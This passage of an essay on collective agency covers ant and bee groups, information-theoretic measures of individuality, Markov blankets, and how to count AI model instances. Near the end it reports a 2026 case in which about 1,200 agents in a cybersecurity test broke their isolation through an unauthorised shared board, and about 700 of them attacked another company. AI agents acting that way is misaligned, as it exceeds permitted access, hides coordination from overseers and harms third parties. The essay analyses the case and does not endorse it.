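| People in groups who could talk | about 75% solved it in under 13 attempts |

People did better than ants on average, though the best ant groups beat the worst human groups. The benefit of talking is less certain than the table suggests, because the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that groups that could talk performed about as well as their average member, and no better than their best one.

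The large ant groups probably succeeded because they changed direction less easily. When an ant grabs the load, it pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds. After that, it mostly pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. With 80 ants, one newcomer makes little difference, so the load keeps going until it meets a wall and then slides along it to an opening. Smaller groups wander back and forth and get stuck in dead ends. Dreyer and colleagues describe the large groups' persistence as a short-term memory of the group as a whole. Simulated ants that follow these two pulling rules perform much like real ones.

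People who couldn't talk also tended to join in once the load was moving. But they quickly agreed on the most obvious move, even when some of them might have thought of a better one alone. The researchers suggest that people supported whatever they expected others to choose. More capable members evidently don't always make a group a more capable agent.

The ant group's goal comes from the individual ants, since every newcomer pulls towards the nest, whereas its memory emerges from the group. The group adds the ability to reach the nest. By Watson's measure, the group therefore has more agency than its members, because it achieves their goal better than they could. By the same measure, the people who couldn't talk had less agency as a group than they had alone.

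*Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) describes another experiment, which shows the group's contribution more clearly. When an obstacle blocks the way to the nest, the load starts to swing from side to side, which helps the ants get round it. The swing results from a conflict between ants that pull towards the nest and ants that follow the load's movement. It isn't an average of what the ants want, because if they all pulled towards the nest the load would press against the obstacle. The two rules, pulling towards the nest and following the load, don't involve obstacles, even though the swing they produce looks like a plan to find a way round.

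*Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023) describes the whole team as "a single effective agent", using a model developed for cells that follow chemical signals. This is a good example of a simpler, group-level description, though physicists use "agent" here for a self-propelled particle, which needn't have goals. The team still depends on what individual ants know. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, explains in CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* that moving together helps the ants get a load over rocks, but individuals have to free it from dead ends.

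### Where a swarm keeps its program

These groups differ in how far their activity starts from within. A simulated flock with nothing around it soon settles into a steady formation, which Reynolds found "rather sterile", and obstacles cause its more interesting movements. The tethered flies, by contrast, kept turning even though nothing around them changed. In real flocks, a turn can begin with one bird and spread through the others like a shock wave. A group's action can start with one member and still be the group's, just as a person's can presumably start with a small number of neurons.

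A honeybee swarm has a better claim to spontaneity than an ant colony that moves because its acorn has broken. The swarm's take-off changes how it interacts with everything around it, and no scout can cause take-off alone because it depends on how many scouts support a site. The ant colony is more like a reactive thermostat, although it still determines where to go.

The group's program is harder to locate. Each bee has rules for dancing, interrupting and responding to a quorum, but none has a plan of the whole search. The swarm could still have a program. Each of a turtle's cells carries its own copy of her genome, and none has a plan for her journey to the beach, but Mayr could still say that the turtle has a program for nesting.

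By the same reasoning, a flock might have a program too. Reynolds could give all his boids the same destination, and the flock would get there even if it had to split to pass an obstacle. This is goal-directed behaviour with a designed program. But each boid has its own copy of the destination and would head for it even without the others, so we can explain the flock's arrival without attributing a goal to the flock.

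A bird that flocks well is more likely to survive and have chicks of its own. Most worker bees and ants leave no offspring, so their rules persist only if their colony produces new queens and males that pass them on. Natural selection has therefore shaped the bees' stop signal largely through the signal's effects on whole colonies. If a program's history determines what it is for, as Mayr's account seems to imply, the bees' rules are a program for the swarm's goal of finding a home, while a bird's rules aren't a program for any goal of the flock.

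The crazy ants' team is harder to classify. Ants keep letting go of the load while others take their places, and the team has no purpose once the food is in the nest. The rules its members follow evolved because they helped colonies bring in food, and the food is for the colony. The team may therefore be less like an agent in its own right than like a hand the colony uses to pick things up.

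## How can agents be told apart when they have no clear boundary?

A team of crazy ants keeps gaining and losing members as it drags its load, so anyone who calls the team an agent has to say which ants belong to it. Barandiaran and colleagues' individuality condition requires a genuine agent to determine for itself what belongs to it.

### Who draws the boundary?

Barandiaran and colleagues begin with a uniform volume of gas, which contains nothing to pick out. Adding distinct objects doesn't settle what counts as one system, because an observer can group them however she likes. A table, pen, paper, computer and lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody works there. Sometimes a force holds the parts together, as gravity does in the solar system, but an observer still has to decide what belongs to the system. They think people often call a robot an agent on equally weak grounds, namely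 that its parts move as a unit and it does something its designer finds useful.

Their main argument is that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, each observer would need another to draw hers, in an infinite regress. So at least one agent must have a boundary that nobody gave it, as living organisms seem to.

The regress shows that some agents must define themselves, but the condition requires all of them to. If human beings have boundaries of their own, the regress stops with them, and they can then draw boundaries around robots and flocks. Barandiaran's group therefore needs its separate arguments about self-maintenance to exclude the robot.

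An agent that defines itself may still not have a clear boundary. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) note in *The information theory of individuality* that a human being consists of about 30 trillion human cells and 37 trillion microbes, and that until recently biologists didn't usually count the microbes as part of the individual.

### Boundaries from prediction

Krakauer and colleagues want a method that visitors to another planet could use without knowing what life there looked like, so it can't rely on membranes or genes. They propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future.

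They measure information in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information I(X; Y) is how much of the uncertainty about X disappears when someone learns Y, and I(X; Y | Z) is the same quantity for someone who already knows Z. If S is the system's present state, E is the environment's present state and S′ is the system's next state, the three main measures are

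A* = I(S′; S)

A = I(S′; S | E)

nC = I(S′; E | S)

A* measures how well the system's present state predicts its next one. A measures how much the system's present state improves that prediction once the environment's state is known, and nC measures how much the environment's state improves it once the system's is known. Krakauer's group calls high A* organismal individuality and high A colonial individuality, while high nC means the environment largely determines what the system does.

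Suppose S and E are independent fair coins that show 0 or 1. Three simple rules for the next state give these scores, in bits:

| Next state of the system | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (it keeps its state) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E (it copies the environment) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S xor E (1 if they differ, 0 if they match) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The third rule works like a staircase light with a switch at each end. If S is 1 and E is an unknown coin flip, the next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so S alone gives no information about it. But someone who also knows that E is 1 can work out that the next state is 0. If she knew only E, she would have to guess, so S now gives her a full bit. Predicting the next state therefore requires knowing both the system and the environment.

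This approach allows individuality to come in degrees and in several kinds. A cell, the body it belongs to and the population around that body can all score well at once. It also allows for a system with no individuals to find. An earlier version of the paper, *The Information Theory of Individuality* by Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), describes a possible system in which no grouping of the parts is better than any other. The names for the kinds of individual are less settled than the formulas. In the earlier version, colonies are expected to have a high value of A* − A, which is −1 for the staircase light, while the 2020 paper identifies them by A alone.

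A high score doesn't make something an agent. A light switch that nobody touches fits the first row of the table, as long as we don't know in advance which way it was left. Its past state perfectly predicts its future state, yet it does nothing. Krakauer and colleagues accept that living individuals also need some way of correcting errors, such as homeostasis, but none of the three measures tests for it.

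A* can also attribute to the system what the environment causes. Suppose the system copies E, as in the second row, but E now keeps its value from one step to the next 98% of the time. A* rises from 0 to about 0.86 bits because the system's current state now predicts well the value of E it will copy next. Similarly, an outdoor thermometer's reading predicts its next reading only because the weather changes slowly. A remains 0 in the copying example, so using both measures avoids the mistake.

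The most serious problem with using A* and A to find a boundary is that they never fall as the system gets bigger, so a system that includes everything scores at least as high as any smaller one. Krakauer's group admits that the measures therefore can't find exact boundaries, and suggests subtracting a penalty for size. But the boundary then depends on how large the penalty is. If including a person's gut microbes adds 0.1 bits, they count as part of her when the penalty for including them is 0.05 bits, but not when it is 0.2.

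*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* describes the goal as finding a system that predicts its own future better than any of its parts, and that would become less predictable if anything were added. Such a system would have a real boundary, but only a measure that can fall when something is added could detect it. The search would also be long because, as *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023) points out, there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment. That is over a million ways for 20 variables and more than 10³⁰ for 100.

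### Can prediction move from individuals to the group?

If individuality comes in degrees, it might shift between a group and its members over time. Researchers have looked for such shifts using A* − A, or non-trivial informational closure (NTIC). NTIC is high when the environment helps predict what a system will do, but the system's own state already contains that information. *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (2020) connects NTIC with systems that model their environments. For example, an animal that has learned the rhythm of the tides no longer needs to see the water to know when to move.

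Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026), in *Community First Theory*, applied the measure to *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism that swims with tiny hairs. They put single cells in round chambers 0.8 millimetres across and filmed each one for about 14 hours as it divided into two, four and then eight. They tracked 105 cells across seven of these communities and used each cell's speed to calculate a stand-in for its kinetic energy. They defined a cell's "environment" as the average energy of the other cells in its chamber.

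Cells whose movement was related to the group's counted as coupled if their NTIC was clearly above zero and as information-closed if it was near zero. Cells whose movement had no detectable relation to the group's counted as independent. A few cells fitted none of these categories.

| Part of the cell's life | Coupled | Information-closed | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 97% | 1% | 2% |
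| Middle | 38% | 27% | 28% |
| Last | 75% | 13% | 10% |

Ikegami and colleagues conclude that the community comes first and individuals emerge from it. They interpret a cell in the information-closed state as having become an agent in its own right while remaining part of the group. They also found that these cells moved less like their mother cells than coupled cells did, but this result is fairly weak because the comparison of all three kinds of cell narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

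Ikegami interprets the number in the opposite way in *Collective Intelligence in LLM Agents*, a set of slides about the same cells. He defines collective agency as "a relocation of predictive information from individuals to the collective" and takes an NTIC near zero as a sign that prediction has moved to the group. The paper's own conclusion includes both interpretations.

The coin examples show why the measure can't be used to decide between the cell and the group. A system that keeps its own state has an NTIC of 1 − 1 = 0, and one that only copies its environment has an NTIC of 0 − 0 = 0. The first is completely self-determined and the second is completely driven from outside, so an NTIC of zero doesn't show whether a system's next state is predicted by its own state or by its environment. Requiring a relation between the cell and the group rules out complete independence, but doesn't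 establish which of them is in charge.

The separate terms are more informative. In the middle of a cell's life, its own movement gave an average of 0.94 bits of information about what it did next, while the movement of the rest of the group gave 0.05. Part of this gap is expected because a cell's speed at one moment is usually close to its speed just before. But the individual cell was still by far the better predictor of itself at the stage when prediction had supposedly shifted to the group. The staircase light shows that such a shift is possible in principle, but the *Tetrahymena* results are weak evidence that it happened.

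### Markov blankets

Another approach looks for a boundary that separates the inside of a system from the outside statistically. A Markov blanket is a set of variables b such that, for someone who knows b, the internal states μ and the external states η give no further information about each other:

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

For a cell, the blanket might be the state of its membrane. Sugar outside affects the chemistry inside only by affecting the membrane, so someone who knew the membrane's exact state would learn nothing more about the inside by measuring the sugar. Theorists usually divide the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.

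Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, argue that every living system has a Markov blanket. They also argue that blankets can be nested, because systems with blankets can assemble into a larger system with its own blanket. A cell's boundary would then lie within an organ's boundary, which would lie within the body's.

*The Problem of Meaning* (2022) uses nesting to explain how the parts of a system sustain one another. Component A supports component B if A's active states cause the sensory states that B needs to survive. If every component gets such support from the others, the whole system produces itself and keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. This would give the enactivists' idea of self-production a mathematical form.

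But Markov blankets are too common to single out living things. Suppose three dominoes stand in a row, and each can fall only if the one before it falls. Once we know whether the middle domino fell, learning whether the first fell doesn't help us predict whether the last did, so the middle domino is a Markov blanket. A blanket may therefore be necessary for being an individual, but it can't be sufficient.

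Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022) make a more fundamental criticism in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They distinguish a Markov blanket in a statistical model from a physical boundary in the world. The mathematics supplies only the blanket in the model, and treating it as a physical boundary requires further philosophical assumptions.

Suppose a gust of wind sometimes knocks over the first and last dominoes but misses the middle one. If the model leaves out the wind, we can learn something about the last domino from seeing the first fall, even when we know the middle one is standing. The middle domino is no longer a blanket by itself, but adding the wind to the model makes it part of one, without any change to the dominoes. Abel and colleagues would call this another case in which the result depends on the observer's frame.

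Defenders can reply that some models are better than others, and that the cell's membrane will be a boundary in most good ones. That seems right for cells, but then biologists are using what they know about membranes to choose the model, so they can't have first learned where the cell ends from the blanket. *The Problem of Meaning* also mentions a criticism by Nave of using blankets to model metabolism. One obvious difficulty is that a cell keeps replacing the molecules in its membrane, so a fixed list of molecules wouldn't remain its boundary for long.

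### Patterns that move, collide and divide

Anything that moves is also hard to define by a fixed list of variables. The standard example is the glider in the Game of Life, a simulated grid whose cells switch on and off according to their neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that changes shape and reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. The cells that make up the glider change as it moves, just as the water around a bacterium changes as it swims.

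Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, looks for patterns that extend across both space and time. Many other methods pick out interesting structures at each moment and then match them from one moment to the next. This usually works for a single glider, but if two gliders collide and one comes out, there may be no good way to say which of them it is. Biehl thinks the Markov blanket approach has this problem too, at least in the form the neuroscientist Karl Friston gave it in 2013.

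Biehl's idea is that every part of an entity makes every other part more probable. Half a cat is much rarer than a whole one, so finding the front of a cat makes it very likely that the back is there too. To test a pattern x, we cut it into parts x₁, x₂ and so on, and compare how often the whole pattern occurs with how often it would occur if the parts were independent:

log₂ [ p(x) / (p(x₁) p(x₂) …) ]

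The pattern is an entity if this number is positive for every possible way of cutting it up. Suppose a pattern has three parts, each of which occurs half the time. The first two occur together 40% of the time, and the third is independent of them, so all three occur together 20% of the time. Cutting the pattern into three gives log₂(0.2/0.125), or about 0.68, which is positive. But cutting off only the third part gives log₂(0.2/(0.4 × 0.5)), which is 0. So the three parts together aren't an entity, although the first two are.

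This definition usefully allows an entity to move, grow or shrink, and allows its existence to depend on what happens in a particular history. It also doesn't need a separate rule to link an entity at one moment with the same entity at the next. But soap bubbles count as entities too, as Biehl acknowledges. The thesis defines action and perception for entities, but leaves goals for later work.

It is also very hard to apply. A glider has 20 live cells over four steps, which can be divided into groups in about 52 trillion ways. Biehl worked out the entities only for systems of two variables. According to the 2020 paper on NTIC, there was no accepted way to identify living structures even in simulated grids of this kind, where researchers know all the rules.

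If S and E always match and never change, no measure that uses only their records can tell whether they are independent. The records would look the same whether each kept its own value or each copied the other's. Flipping S would distinguish the two cases, because E would change at the next step if they copy each other but stay as it was if each keeps its own value.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, builds a definition on this test. It starts from a lineage, a series of regions, one for each time step, that meets two conditions:

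- The contents change by only a few bits at each step, where the number of bits is the length of the shortest program that turns one region's contents into the next, or back again.
- If someone disturbs an earlier region, a later one shows what the disturbance was.

Two lineages belong to different individuals if disturbing one has almost no effect on the other. The first condition isn't enough by itself, because a simple object's lineage could lead into empty space, which takes very few bits to describe. The second condition rules this out, because disturbing the object would have no effect there.

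The definition covers individuals that split and merge. In one simulated world, a cell switches on if an odd number of its neighbours were on. Doubrovinski proves that a square pattern q cells wide in this world divides into four separate individuals by step q. The number of individuals depends on how many bits count as "a few", and a division is more definite if it holds over a wider range of thresholds.

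This is probably the best account of why two identical things count as two. But it applies to deterministic systems whose history someone can rerun with one detail changed, and nobody can do that with an ant colony. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given result. In practice, people have to disturb one thing and watch another, as they do when testing for goals.

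### Models, instances and groups of AI agents

These questions are unusually practical for present AI systems, because anyone with the right files can copy them exactly. A company trains a model, which is a large set of numbers called weights. It can run thousands of instances of the model at once, each with its own instructions and record of what has happened so far. Instances can also send each other messages and work in groups.

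In *The Pando Problem* (2025), Kulveit illustrates the puzzle with Pando, an aspen in Utah that looks like a forest of about 47,000 trees but grows from a single root system. People are used to beings with one body and one mind each, so their intuitions about counting individuals may be a poor guide to AI systems.

| Candidate for the agent | What unites it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | a single set of weights | does nothing until someone runs it |
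| Running instance | one continuing record of inputs and outputs | may be brief, and someone can copy it halfway through |
| Coordinated group | messages between its members | members can join, leave or disagree |

Doubrovinski's test suggests that each running instance is a separate individual, at least when instances can't communicate. Two instances that start with the same weights and instructions may have identical contents, but typing a sentence to one doesn't affect the other, so they are separate. Changing the weights before either starts would affect both, which makes the model more like a shared ancestor than a shared body. If someone copies an instance halfway through a task and gives the copies different instructions, one individual becomes two.

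Communication weakens this separation, because what happens to one instance can then affect the others. Ikegami describes Alter3, a humanoid robot with several modules that exchange information. When a person talks to it, the modules reorganise and NTIC moves towards zero. He takes this as a sign that the agent is the whole coordinated system and not any single module, but this interpretation has the same weakness as it does for *Tetrahymena*.

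A much larger example comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked another company, Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, described the agents' coordination in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The roughly 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

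Treating the model as the agent fits this case badly. If the same model ran all 1,200 instances, we would have to say that one agent both joined the attack and stayed out of it. A person can do different things with each hand, but she usually knows what both are doing without having to send a message. The instances had to post messages to learn what the others were doing, much as separate people would.

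The case for treating the 700 as a group agent is stronger, since they took part in the same attack and had a way to coordinate. But the group's boundary is uncertain, because an instance might have posted something useful without joining the attack, or joined without reading the others' posts. The number of messages shows that the agents could influence one another, but it doesn't measure how much each one depended on the rest. Finding out would require rerunning the test with a few agents' posts changed and counting how many of the others acted differently. If most of them acted the same way, the 700 would be more like a crowd with the same idea than a single agent.

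### Does an agent have to be countable?

There may be no definite number of agents to count. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) criticises definitions that start with an agent already separate from its environment, because they leave out the process that separated the two. This process, which the paper calls individuation, can be gradual. The paper suggests starting with the process and treating finished individuals as its results.

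A dividing bacterium supports part of this view. Halfway through, there may be no fact about whether it is one bacterium or two, but it still takes in sugar and maintains itself. So something can be an agent, or at least a case of agency, when nobody can say how many agents there are.

In other cases there are several right answers because there are several things to count. A pack of cards is both one pack and 52 cards. Similarly, there could be both 1,200 instances and one group in the OpenAI case, if the group meets the conditions for being an agent. Those who allow agents inside agents already accept this kind of double counting.

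It is harder to do without a boundary than without a definite number of agents. Interactional asymmetry compares what a system does with what its environment does, so it requires some division between them. We also can't say whether a goal belongs to a group or to its members unless we can distinguish the group from its members. But the division can be rough. Whether a bacterium is swimming towards food doesn't depend on whether a molecule halfway through its membrane counts as inside or outside.

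Exact numbers matter when people attach rights or duties to each agent. The court's procedure gives each judge one vote, which works because nobody can copy a judge. If each running instance of a model had a vote, whoever could afford to run the most instances would win. Someone predicting what the instances will do can choose whichever unit gives the best predictions and switch when it stops working, but people running a vote have to agree on the unit beforehand, even if nothing in the systems themselves makes that unit the right one.
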